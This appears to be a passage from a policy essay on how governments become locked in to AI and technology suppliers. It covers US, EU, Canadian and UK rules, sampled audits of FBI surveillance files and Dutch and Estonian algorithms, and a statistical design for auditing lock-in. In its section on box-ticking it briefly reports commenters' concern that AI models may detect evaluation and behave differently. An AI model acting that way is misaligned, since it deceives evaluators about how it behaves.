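OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, requires them to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, services or safety, or on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. This definition depends on how much harm a system could do, so a records system that nobody could replace would not count as high-impact if it only filed documents. The Federation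 of American Scientists also finds that M-25-21 leaves more to each agency than the Biden-era guidance did, which makes consistent implementation harder.

M-25-22, which covers purchases, requires contracts to include terms that reduce the risk of switching becoming too expensive, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and agency rights to code produced under the contract. OMB also tells agencies to look for obstacles to leaving when suppliers demonstrate their products, and to decide "where practicable" what would make them stop using a system. These requirements cover most of the right subjects, but M-25-22 does not call for testing the terms or estimating how long leaving would take. Its instructions on closing a contract apply only once the agency has decided not to extend it, which would have been much too late in the NHS.

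It also exempts national security systems and the intelligence agencies. The classified networks where the Pentagon found Claude hardest to replace therefore fall outside the main federal rule against AI lock-in. Even if there are good reasons to keep such contracts secret, secrecy doesn't justify omitting an exit plan.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, has set more detailed terms in a clause on large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must help the government move its data in open or standard formats and may not impose restrictions that materially impair a move to another service. They must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If the company behind a model retires it, the contractor has five business days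 to tell the government and must make its best efforts to provide the successor. Thirty days is short for an agency whose security reviews take months, but it is better than no advance notice.

The clause protects data better than it protects the workflows and configurations built around it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final version excludes logs and metadata from the outputs the government owns. An agency could use old logs to check whether a new model behaves like the one it replaces. Contractors also keep their existing workflows, configurations and know-how, along with whatever they develop for several customers.

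An agency could also lose a model it owns at the end of a contract because nobody asked for a copy in time. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the government owns custom developments made specially for it, which can include a model that the contractor has tuned on the agency's data. But the contractor must delete them at closeout unless the contracting officer says otherwise in writing. Deletion is a sensible default for privacy.

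FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* also reports that the government may suspend its use of a model at any time, and that if a contract ends through the contractor's fault, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value towards decommissioning. The agency presumably pays the rest. Because GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, it can withdraw it without the public comment period that formal rulemaking involves.

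### What European, Canadian and British rules cover

The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, gives customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch suppliers. A supplier can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Charges for switching become illegal in January 2027. These rules limit the delays and end the switching fees that a supplier controls, but they don't shorten the customer's own procurement, testing and retraining, which took up most of the time in the cases above. The Act also relaxes several of these duties for services that a supplier has largely custom-built for one customer, as large government systems often are.

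The European Commission's 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework grades suppliers for public contracts from level 0 to level 4 on eight objectives and combines the results in a weighted score. The supply chain counts for 20%, technology (including open standards) for 15%, and environmental sustainability for 5%. The framework mainly measures how far people outside the EU could control or interrupt a service. The sudden shutdown of two Anthropic models on a US government order showed that this risk is real, but it differs from lock-in, because a European supplier could score well and still be very hard to leave. A high score on one objective can also make up for a low score on another, although buyers can limit this by setting a minimum level for each.

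Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they automate decisions, covers how reversible the effects are for the person concerned. The lowest of its four levels is for brief effects that are easy to reverse, and the highest is for permanent ones. A department could therefore get a low score for software that issues parking permits, because a wrongly refused driver can apply again, even if it could not replace the software.

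Under Britain's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. The toolkit lists nine risk categories, including finance, fairness, security and technical robustness. None is named lock-in, though the financial questions mention replacement costs. The score doesn't depend on whether a harm can be reversed. A fault with likelihood 2 and impact 4 scores 8 whether the department can switch the system off that afternoon or only in three years. Since teams are told to reassess risks until a system is retired, a department could add its estimated exit time to the same workbook and track whether it grows.

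### Measuring lock-in from the outside

Several of these rules rely on suppliers to document their own systems. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why a well-documented system can still perform poorly. In the model, a supplier decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is useful only if the buyer can act on what it finds, for example by leaving or demanding compensation. If switching is expensive, the buyer can do little, so it monitors less. The supplier is then less likely to face a penalty, so it spends less on preventing harm while still meeting the minimum standard of openness that got it the contract.

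In the model, a switching cost of s reduces the value of the buyer's remedies to 1 ÷ (1 + s) of what it would otherwise be, so when s is 9, the remedies keep a tenth of their value. In a worked example where the chance of harm would be 60% without any prevention, it is 37% when s is 9 and 27% when s is cut to 1. Adding strong independent audits reduces the chance of harm to zero.

The last result does not depend on the lower switching cost, because under Burnat and Davidson's formula, audits 42% as strong as they assume would eliminate the harm at any level of lock-in. The numbers are illustrative, not drawn from real contracts, so they cannot show that audits work better than portability in practice. The model does give a reason to worry about lock-in even when the authority does not want to leave, because a customer who cannot leave may get a worse product without noticing.

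Burnat and Davidson also list things that researchers could measure. For lock-in these are:

- models that the buyer has tuned and can run only with one supplier;
- prompts and connecting software that work with only one supplier's model;
- the cost of moving data out and of retraining;
- how often buyers hold a new competition, and how often they change supplier.

A reviewer could collect most of these from contracts and technical records. Usage figures would also help, and they may become easier to get. GovCIO Media's *White House Memo Centralizes IT Contract Oversight Under CIOs* reports that a newer OMB memorandum, M-26-10, requires future federal technology contracts to disclose prices and usage to the government. For the NHS platform, journalists had to use freedom of information law to get the equivalent figures.

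Each measure needs careful interpretation. Buyers who rarely change supplier may be trapped or satisfied. Counting the credible bidders in each new competition also helps, because a satisfied buyer may still have no alternatives. The list covers only technology dependency. For surveillance, a reviewer could count the purposes an authority has added since the first authorisation. For emergency powers, the reviewer could record how many renewals legislators passed unchanged and whether they saw the relevant evidence before voting.

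### The cost of delay

People who could benefit from a system go without it while it is under review. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. Companies made similar complaints about GSA's draft clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractors' coalition feared a "chilling effect" and that some firms might avoid GSA contracts altogether. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, commenters at a public session in July called the 30 days' notice commercially impracticable. GSA kept the notice period but narrowed the range of contracts the clause covers.

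These companies have an interest in fewer rules, but part of their argument raises a real concern about lock-in. An authority can leave a supplier only if another is available. If compliance is so expensive that only the largest companies bid, an authority with portable data may still have no other supplier to move it to. In a related letter, more than 230 companies said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help users avoid dependence on one provider. Nvidia warned that the draft would have excluded these models from government work. The final clause exempts fully open models from the requirement to pass on its foreign-control rules, but not models for which only the weights are published.

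The option-value example gives a rough idea of how much delay is acceptable. Suppose the system would last five years and a review takes three months. If the delay only removes the first three months of benefit, the authority loses a twentieth of its expected gain of 60, which is 3. A prompt exit adds 30 after subtracting the price of exiting. The review is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of securing an exit that officials would otherwise have missed. An 18-month review would lose 18, so it would need a chance of more than 60%. On these figures, short reviews of large commitments are easier to justify than long reviews of small ones.

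Emergencies are the hardest case, because delay does the most harm then and several of the most durable arrangements in the table began in emergencies. An authority can act at once and review the decision later, provided someone sets the review date at the start. A review of the £1 contract three months into the pandemic would have delayed nothing, and reviewers could have asked who would own the workflows that NHS staff and Palantir were about to build together.

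### Box-ticking

Officials who must complete a form learn which answers get it approved. Burnat and Davidson accept that this could happen with the audits they recommend, because the auditor and the organisation it audits can both benefit when an audit looks rigorous. In France, supporters of the camera software kept calling the trial a success despite the official evaluation. An exit plan is especially easy to fake, because nobody will find out whether it works until the authority tries to leave.

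The best protection is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. A working copy of a department's case files on a rival's system is better evidence than a written assurance that its data is portable, because the department can't produce the copy unless the assurance is true. Tests also have limits. Commenters told GSA that models may detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently. This affects exit tests less, because they check the authority's preparations more than the model's behaviour, but a department could still pick its easiest office for the test.

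Auditors can also detect empty answers if every review records how long the authority expects an exit to take. When an authority does leave, they can compare the forecast with how long the exit took, and they can repeat the test export at authorities that stay. They will soon be able to recognise departments that always forecast six months and take two years. Auditors should choose which decisions to check without announcing them in advance, because officials would otherwise prepare only the files they expected auditors to read.

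## What audits by sample have found

No published audit seems to have sampled government decisions to find out how many are locked in. Auditors have sampled surveillance applications, algorithms and AI systems, but mainly to check for errors, bias and weak security. Their work shows what a sample can establish, and a few of their findings are also relevant to how easily an authority could stop using a system.

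| Audit | What the auditors examined | Chosen from | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department, 2020–21 | 29 applications to put Americans under surveillance | More than 700 from eight FBI offices | Judgement, keeping roughly the usual mix of cases |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Nine algorithms | Algorithms in use in government | Impact, risk and variety |
| Netherlands, 2024 | 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported | Central government and related bodies | Organisations that affect citizens and businesses |
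| Estonia, 2024 | Three AI systems | More than 140 public-sector uses of AI | Potential impact |

None of these auditors chose decisions at random. Picking by hand is a good way to find problems, because the auditor can go straight to the decisions that look riskiest or affect the most people. But it cannot show how common the problems are, which requires drawing at random from a complete list, so that every decision has a known chance of selection.

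### Surveillance applications at the FBI

The FBI must apply to the FISA court to monitor or search an American as a suspected foreign agent. Only the government appears before the court, so nobody there challenges its facts. Since 2001 the FBI has therefore required its agents to keep a "Woods File" containing a document to support every factual statement in an application. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form before the application goes to court.

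In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications that the FBI had made to monitor one person. To find out whether that case was unusual, his auditors visited eight field offices of different sizes and picked 29 applications from the previous five years. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported that the FBI could not find the original files for four of the 29, and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application.

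The FISA court responded by ordering the department to assess the errors in all 29 applications. FBI lawyers found more, and the department eventually reported 209 errors in 27 applications to the court. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the inspector general's final report, identifies another 209 statements whose supporting documents existed but were not in the file. The two totals seem to match by coincidence.

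### How serious the errors were

The department judged four of the 209 errors material, meaning relevant to whether the court should have found probable cause for surveillance. It concluded that none of the 209 had undermined the court's decisions. The table shows how it classified the other 205.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differed from the source document | 93 | The application said the target had returned from a country of concern; the file named a country on another continent |
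| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The application said an informant had heard something from the target's relative; the file did not mention a relative |
| Wrong source named | 15 | The application credited social media for an informant's report |

In July 2020 the FBI said, correctly, that the non-material errors included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates, but 124 of the 201 it knew about at the time were of other kinds. Outsiders may also struggle to see why naming the wrong continent for a trip was not material, when one of the four material errors was saying that a target supported a group instead of a cause. There may be a good reason, since support for a group could be central to a case in which the trip was a minor detail, but the public cannot check because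 the applications are secret.

The inspector general had decided not to judge how serious any error was, so the figure that mattered most to the public debate came from the department under audit. The department's written definition of "material", from 2009, concerned the court's decision, while the auditors were testing whether agents had followed the rule about supporting documents. The inspector general's description of widespread non-compliance and the department's description of four errors relevant to probable cause could therefore both be accurate.

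Officials also disagreed about what counted as an error. In 30 instances, FBI field staff said something was not an error, but the department's lawyers later reported it to the court as one. A field office dismissed one omission as "subjective" and immaterial, but the lawyers later classed it as material.

An audit of lock-in would invite the same argument. If an auditor reported lock-in because a ministry needs nine months to leave a supplier, the ministry could reply that this is only an inconvenience. The auditor should therefore define the levels of severity, and decide who will assign them, before anyone reviews a file.

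The error rate also depends on what is counted. According to the FBI, the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, and reviewers had flagged 64 of them, or 2.4%. Errors appeared in 27 of the 29 applications, or 93%. The first figure describes how reliable a typical statement was, but the second better shows whether the court usually received a fully accurate application.

### What the 29 applications could not show

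The inspector general warned that the results did not apply to applications outside the sample, and a later count supported the warning. In the sample, the FBI could not find 4 of 29 Woods Files, or 14%. At that rate, nearly 1,000 files would be missing for 7,000 applications. After the March 2020 memorandum, the FBI had its offices look for the Woods Files of more than 7,000 applications, and they found that at least 183, or about 2.6%, were missing or incomplete.

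The full count is a minimum because field offices reported their own failures, and did so in inconsistent formats. It also covered more kinds of application than the sample did, but part of the gap may come from the choice of offices. Apart from the four files in the sample, the missing and incomplete files came from 21 of the 56 field offices, so the result of visiting eight depends heavily on which eight the auditors pick.

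Renewals bear on lock-in, but the pandemic prevented the auditors from examining them in depth. A surveillance order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and an agent renewing it is supposed to verify the old facts again. Some agents said they checked only the new ones. In one case, errors or unsupported statements in the first application reappeared in every renewal. An early mistake can persist because each renewal relies on the application before it.

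The audit had considerable consequences even though it could not produce an overall error rate. The FBI and the department agreed with all ten recommendations in the final report, and had done enough to close five of them by the time it was published. The attorney general authorised a new internal audit office at the FBI. The hand-picked sample was enough to show that supervisors had signed off faulty files in every office visited, and these remedies depended on that finding.

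### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers one algorithm at each of nine public bodies. The auditors looked for algorithms from several fields, such as welfare and security, that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They had written their list of basic requirements the year before, in consultation with many government organisations, so the audited bodies had less room than the FBI to dispute afterwards what counted as a failure.

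Only three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements: one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments. Six of the nine bodies did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The auditors had deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so these results do not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient.

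The audit found weaknesses that would make it harder to stop using an algorithm, although it did not examine whether any of the nine bodies could do so. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which would also make it hard to tell whether a rival's product was better.

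Another public body, the Social Insurance Bank, had already stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets. The court warned that withdrawing it carried risks too. Staff had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The bank was evidently able to stop using the algorithm, but the court did not quantify these drawbacks. That algorithm could not have been among the nine because the auditors considered only algorithms in current use. A study of lock-in that followed the same rule would miss every system that an authority had managed to drop, and so would make lock-in look more common than it is.

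The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action on the findings. In its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the court called the police and migration service's response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. The police have since discontinued their crime-forecasting system, according to a headline linked from NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024). The headline gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the audit contributed.

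### An incomplete register

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) surveyed AI use in the Dutch central government for its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. All 70 organisations it approached replied. They listed 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were continuing experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. Only 22 of the 433 (5%) were in the government's public register of algorithms.

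This figure makes the register look somewhat worse than it was. Organisations did not have to register every system, and under national policy they had until the end of 2025 to register the ones with a substantial impact. Many of the 433 systems were experiments or had already ended. But even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the 120 systems in use. An auditor who drew a random sample from the register would have learned little about the unregistered systems.

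The court's own list also leaves out military and national-security systems and civil servants' personal use of tools such as ChatGPT. The organisations reported on themselves, and the court did not check whether their answers were correct or complete. Some may not have known about all the AI they had. One organisation told the court that ordinary software increasingly contains AI, so a buyer can acquire it without realising. Outside suppliers had sold the organisations 83 of the 287 systems they were using or testing.

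The organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 of those 287 systems (46%), had not assessed the risks of 81, and did not know whether they had for the other 74. Some said an experiment was still at too early a stage to assess. That is reasonable for a small trial, but a third of the systems that organisations rated as high risk also had no assessment.

The ratings are not very reliable. Organisations put 155 systems in the lowest risk category of the EU's AI Act and only 30 in the high-risk one. The court pointed out that they have an incentive to rate systems low, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. One organisation rated its system for comparing fingerprints as minimal risk, another as limited and a third as high. This may be because they use the systems for different purposes, which the Act takes into account. But an auditor who relied on these ratings to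 decide what to examine could easily miss important systems.

The court also asked whether the systems were performing as expected. Its English summary, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), reports that organisations did not know for 35% of the systems in use, sometimes because they had not set goals in advance. An organisation without goals also has no threshold for deciding when to stop using a system.

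The figures for ended systems are the closest these audits come to evidence on reversibility. Of the 141 ended systems, 121 were experiments and only 20 had been in regular use. Organisations said that 58% of the 141 had performed as expected or better, and that they sometimes lacked the capacity to develop an experiment further. Dutch public bodies therefore seem able to drop AI systems early on. It is harder to say how often they drop established ones, because the court asked specifically about experiments that had ended in the past five years but not about systems retired after regular use, so the true number of retired systems may be higher than 20.

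A short investigation of this kind contains no judgements or recommendations. This one prompted questions from a parliamentary committee, and the state secretary's answers of 8 November 2024 appear in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024).

The court's next relevant audit dealt with cloud services, where dependence on suppliers is a more direct concern. In January 2025 it reported that central government had started using cloud services without thoroughly considering the implications and risks, according to the news summary on its page *ICT and open data*.

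### Three Estonian systems

Estonia's audit was much smaller. *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias Within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024), from the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office, covers the government chatbot service Bürokratt, automated border gates, and OTT, a tool connected with the unemployment insurance fund. The auditors chose these systems because of the harm they could do if they discriminated or if someone misused them. They had planned to study systems that make decisions without a human, but found that the Estonian public sector hardly used any, so they widened the audit to include other AI systems with a high risk of discrimination.

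The auditors studied policy documents and research, spoke with three experts, and sent 15 questions to the bodies involved with the systems. Auditors checking for lock-in could reuse some of the questions, such as who manages the system and whether people can dispute a decision. None of the 15 covers how the authority would replace the system or do without it.

The report acknowledges that three experts are a small sample, but adds that they directly influence the systems in question. Their role gives them useful knowledge, but also a reason to see the systems favourably. The project's partners planned to use the audit to develop a checklist for assessing other systems, and a hand-picked set of examples suits that purpose well.

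### Whether the prospect of an audit changes behaviour

Random selection could also improve the decisions that auditors never examine. Suppose an office makes 100 decisions a year, each of which needs an exit plan that takes two days to write, and auditors check five of the plans. If they announce the five in advance, officials need to write only those five. If they choose at random afterwards, each plan has a 5% chance of selection. An official should then write a proper plan whenever

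chance of selection × cost of being caught without one > cost of writing it

If the penalty for being caught is equivalent to 60 days' work, the left side is 0.05 × 60 = 3 days, so the official is better off writing all 100 plans. If the penalty is equivalent to only 20 days' work, the left side is 1 day, and the official is better off taking the risk. A random draw therefore deters officials only if a bad result carries a large enough penalty.

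The FBI's earlier internal reviews gave agents little reason to expect that a careless file would cause them trouble. FBI and Justice Department lawyers already checked some applications for accuracy, but at the eight offices that Horowitz's auditors visited, they had checked only 42 of more than 700 applications in five years, or about 6%. The offices knew in advance which applications the lawyers would look at and had time to collect the documents. The lawyers still recorded about 390 problems, but they classed none as material, and headquarters did not use the results to assess the people responsible.

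The department later said it would stop telling offices in advance which applications it would review. That should help, but the effect would be hard to isolate because the FBI was changing its training, forms and supervision at about the same time. A better test is to choose offices for audit at random, then compare their later conduct with that of the offices not chosen. Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery, which allows this comparison. A lottery also protects auditors from plausible accusations of targeting opponents or sparing friends.

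Audits can also encourage box-ticking. One FBI field office complained that agents were being diverted from presenting accurate facts on material issues to creating "picture perfect Woods binders". Some Dutch organisations told the court that developers were losing time to paperwork. The inspector general considered responses like the FBI office's dismissive, and the errors in the sample support his view. But the office had a point, because an application can leave out a fact in the target's favour even if the file supports every statement it makes. In May 2020 the department began checking a sample of applications for such omissions. Its officials said the new reviews took a lot of time but had already proved useful.

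## How to design a sampling audit for lock-in

Auditors can build a random audit of lock-in from standard steps in financial auditing and survey research, although nobody seems to have tested the combination. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), written for the agency's own auditors, is a useful guide to most of these steps.

### What counts as one decision

The sampling unit could be a contract award, a renewal, an extension to a new use, or a legal instrument such as a decree or a declaration of emergency. An audit can mix these, but it should not count one arrangement many times. The US declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979 and has renewed it every year since. An auditor who listed each renewal would record one durable power as more than 40 cases of lock-in.

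Limiting the audit to decisions from a single past year prevents most of this repetition. It also includes arrangements that an authority has since dropped, which the Dutch auditors missed because they considered only algorithms in current use. But a one-year list would leave out arrangements that continued without a new decision, such as India's Aadhaar database, and these may be among the hardest to end. Auditors can include them by counting each open-ended arrangement as one decision to leave it in place that year.

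Split contracts cause a similar problem. Suppose a department buys one system through five small contracts, and the auditors review one contract in 16. The system has about a 28% chance of appearing in the sample, compared with 6% for a system bought through one contract. Each of the five contracts may also look easy to end, because the dependence is visible only when someone reads them together. Auditors should therefore group all the contracts for each system before drawing the sample, whatever the department's reason for splitting them.

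### Building the list

The sampling frame is the list from which auditors draw their sample. GAO calls the difference between this list and the full population the "sampling gap", and gives the example of a telephone survey of all adults, which cannot reach people without a telephone. The gap can be very large for government AI, as the Dutch register of algorithms showed.

No single register is likely to cover all four kinds of decision. Procurement notices show purchases, official journals show laws and decrees, and privacy assessments show many databases. Payment records may reveal unannounced contracts. A free trial may appear only in a department's list of installed software.

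A decision that appears in several registers is more likely to be selected than one that appears once. The simplest remedy is to merge the registers and delete the duplicates. If that is impractical, GAO suggests drawing a sample from each register and checking how many registers contain each selected item. The auditors then keep a random half of the items that appear in two registers and a random third of those that appear in three.

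Auditors can also use the overlap between registers to make a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from all of them. Suppose a procurement register contains 300 AI systems, privacy assessments cover 200, and 60 systems appear in both. The procurement register then includes 30% of the systems with a privacy assessment. If it also includes 30% of all systems, there are 1,000 in total, of which 560 are in neither source. This assumes that being in one source doesn't make a system more likely to be in the other. In practice, some departments are probably more careful than others about recording their systems in both, so the true total is likely to be higher.

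### Sorting decisions into groups

Suppose a government made 2,000 decisions in a year and auditors can review 230. If every decision had the same chance of selection, the sample would include only about five of the 40 largest. Auditors can avoid this with a stratified sample, in which they sort the decisions into groups and draw from each separately, and can use a different rate for each.

Auditors can also review every decision in the most important group. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out sampling methods for audits of EU funds, calls such a group an "exhaustive stratum". It usually contains the most expensive items, but auditors may add others using their judgement. An audit of lock-in would need that freedom because important decisions can involve relatively little money. The French camera experiment, for example, cost less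 than €1 million.

In other respects the EU's rules are a poor model for auditing lock-in, because the Commission designed them to find errors in spending. The error rate covers only items with a value above zero, so it would exclude Palantir's free work for Homes for Ukraine. One of the two standard methods selects items in proportion to their monetary value, so Palantir's £1 pandemic contract with the NHS would have almost no chance of being selected. An audit of lock-in should measure size by the number of people affected and the powers granted, as well as by price.

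The list may not contain enough information to sort decisions this way. GAO describes how researchers surveying German civilians in 1945 solved this problem. They wanted groups by age and sex but had to draw names from rationing lists that were in constant use. They could quickly take a fairly large sample of names, classify those people, and then choose a smaller number from each class to interview. Auditors could likewise spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 files and then choose which ones to spend several days on.

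### How many decisions to review

The simplest question is how many decisions auditors must review to have a good chance of finding at least one case of lock-in. If a share p of decisions is locked in, one random decision has a chance of 1 − p of not being locked in. The chance that n random decisions contain no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

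| Share of decisions locked in | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If auditors review 59 random decisions out of 2,000 and find no lock-in, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 2,000 are locked in, but up to 99 of them could still be.

The formula assumes a very long list. On a short one, each harmless decision the auditors set aside makes the next draw slightly more likely to find a case, so they need fewer reviews. GAO calls this method "discovery sampling" and gives the example of a list of 500 items with a 1% error rate. For that list, the auditors need 225 reviews instead of 299.

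Finding one locked-in decision proves that lock-in exists and may justify a larger audit, but auditors can infer very little from it about how common lock-in is. In the same example, GAO wrongly says that auditors who find one error know the error rate is at least the 1% they were looking for. By GAO's own table, a sample of 225 from the list of 500 has a 45% chance of catching an error even if the list contains only one, a rate of 0.2%.

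Legal minimums can also be too small. The European Commission requires a statistical sample to have at least 30 units, with at least three in each group from which auditors draw at random. If 5% of decisions were locked in, a sample of 30 would have a 21% chance of missing them all. Thirty may be enough to check whether a reliable payment system still works, but it is too few for a first estimate of a rare problem.

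### Drawing and reviewing the sample

The auditors should draw the sample with a random-number program. The *RAT-STATS Companion Manual* (2010), a guide to free software from the inspector general for the US health department, shows how to choose 10 payments from 1,000 using a starting number, or seed, of 12345. Anyone with the same program, list and seed can repeat the draw to check it. But an official who knew the seed beforehand could predict which files the auditors would choose. The auditors can guard against this by fixing the list first and then taking the seed from something nobody controls, such as the next national lottery result.

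The program also produces four spare payments. The auditors should use them only if a selected item turns out not to belong on the list. If a department could swap a missing or embarrassing file for a spare, the sample would make its records look better than they are.

At least two people should then review each decision without seeing each other's answers. They also shouldn't know whether anyone had flagged it as risky, because that could influence them. They can use the questions about authority, exit time, cost and dependants from the earlier comparison of cases, but the audit also needs a yes-or-no answer for each decision that can be counted. Each reviewer could estimate the chance that the decision would survive for ten years under governments that wanted to end it, and call it locked in if the chance is at least 80%. Because this threshold is arbitrary, the auditors should set it before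 the draw and publish the individual estimates, so that others can see how much a threshold of 70% or 90% would change the count.

Raw agreement between reviewers is misleading when lock-in is rare. Suppose two reviewers each call 10 of 100 decisions locked in, but they agree on only five of those. They also agree that 85 decisions are not locked in, so they agree on 90 of 100. Yet chance alone would produce a lot of agreement:

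0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

Cohen's kappa, a common measure, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The reviewers' agreement is therefore less than half of the possible improvement over chance. A third reviewer can settle the disputed cases, but the auditors should still publish the original agreement score. If it is low, the definition of lock-in is probably too vague, which a larger sample will not fix.

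### From the sample to an estimate

Suppose the auditors review the 40 largest decisions, 90 of the 360 smaller ones that a quick screening flagged as risky, and 100 of the remaining 1,600.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Found locked in | Decisions each review represents | Estimated total locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 40 | 40 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Flagged | 360 | 90 | 18 | 4 | 72 |
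| Others | 1,600 | 100 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| All | 2,000 | 230 | 32 | | 116 |

The best estimate is that 116 decisions, or 5.8%, are locked in. The reviewers found lock-in in 32 of the 230 files they read, or 14%, but that figure overstates the overall rate because the auditors deliberately read a larger share of the risky files. Financial auditors routinely project from a sample to the whole list in this way, and IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), Ireland's version of the international standard, has a section on it.

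A different random draw would have produced a different number. For each group, the usual formula for the variance of the estimated total, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one draw to another, is

variance = N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

where N is the number of decisions in the group, n is the number reviewed and p is the share of those that were locked in. The term 1 − n/N shrinks as the auditors review more of the group. It is zero for the largest decisions, because the auditors read them all. The other groups contribute

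- Flagged: 360² × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 89 ≈ 175
- Others: 1,600² × 0.9375 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 99 ≈ 475

These add up to 650. The square root is 25.5, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 50 at 95% confidence, so the range is 66 to 166 decisions, or 3.3% to 8.3%. The same formula reproduces an example from GAO. Auditors sampled 100 payroll records at each of three military bases and estimated that 650 of 3,000 contained errors, with a range of 527 to 773.

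About 73% of the variance comes from the 1,600 unflagged decisions, where the auditors found only two cases. Each case there adds 16 to the estimate, so the total would have been 100 if the auditors had happened to find one and 132 if they had found three.

The range is also approximate because there are only two cases. For this group alone, the formula gives a range from −11 to 75, but the number of locked-in decisions can't be negative. An exact calculation for two cases in 100 puts the rate between 0.2% and 7%, or about 4 to 113 decisions. The true total could therefore be well above 166, so the auditors should publish the exact range for this group beside the rough one for the whole list.

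Dividing the 190 sampled reviews differently would hardly help. Neyman allocation, which gives more reviews to groups that are large or varied, would move about 16 reviews from the flagged group to the others and reduce the margin from 50 to 49. Reviewing another 300 unflagged decisions would reduce the margin to about 32, if the rate there stayed at 2%. Stratifying has not made the estimate much more precise, since a simple random sample of 230 decisions from the whole list would have had a margin of about 57. GAO gives a similar warning about samples that count how often something occurs. The main benefit of stratifying here is that the auditors have read all 40 of the largest decisions.

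None of these ranges allows for missing files. Suppose the auditors could not obtain 10 of the 100 unflagged files and found two cases of lock-in in the other 90. The estimate for the whole unflagged group is 32 cases if none of the missing files would have shown lock-in, and 192 if all of them would. In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission lets auditors replace or exclude items whose documents are unavailable. But an audit of lock-in should report both extremes, because an authority that cannot find its contract may have particular trouble leaving it.

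### Screening documents with a language model

If two reviewers each spend three days on every one of 230 decisions, they will need 1,380 working days between them, or more than six years of one person's time. Auditors will therefore want a language model to read some of the documents.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest, an image-sharing company, uses to estimate each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels the sampled posts, which the paper reports is about 15 times faster than human review alone and less than a tenth of the cost. The results correlate only weakly with users' complaints, which is a reason not to judge how common lock-in is from newspaper scandals. The savings would probably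 be smaller for government decisions, because contracts are much longer than posts and Pinterest's rules are more precise than any definition of lock-in.

Pinterest also uses safety models to decide which posts to sample, giving posts with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection. Every listed post still has some chance, and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances, as the weights of 4 and 16 did above. Inaccurate risk scores therefore make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

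Auditors can safely use a language model in this way to choose which decisions to flag. In the example with 2,000 decisions, the screening did poorly, missing an estimated 32 of the 104 locked-in decisions outside the largest group. The total of 116 still includes those 32 because people reviewed a sample of the decisions the screening had not flagged.

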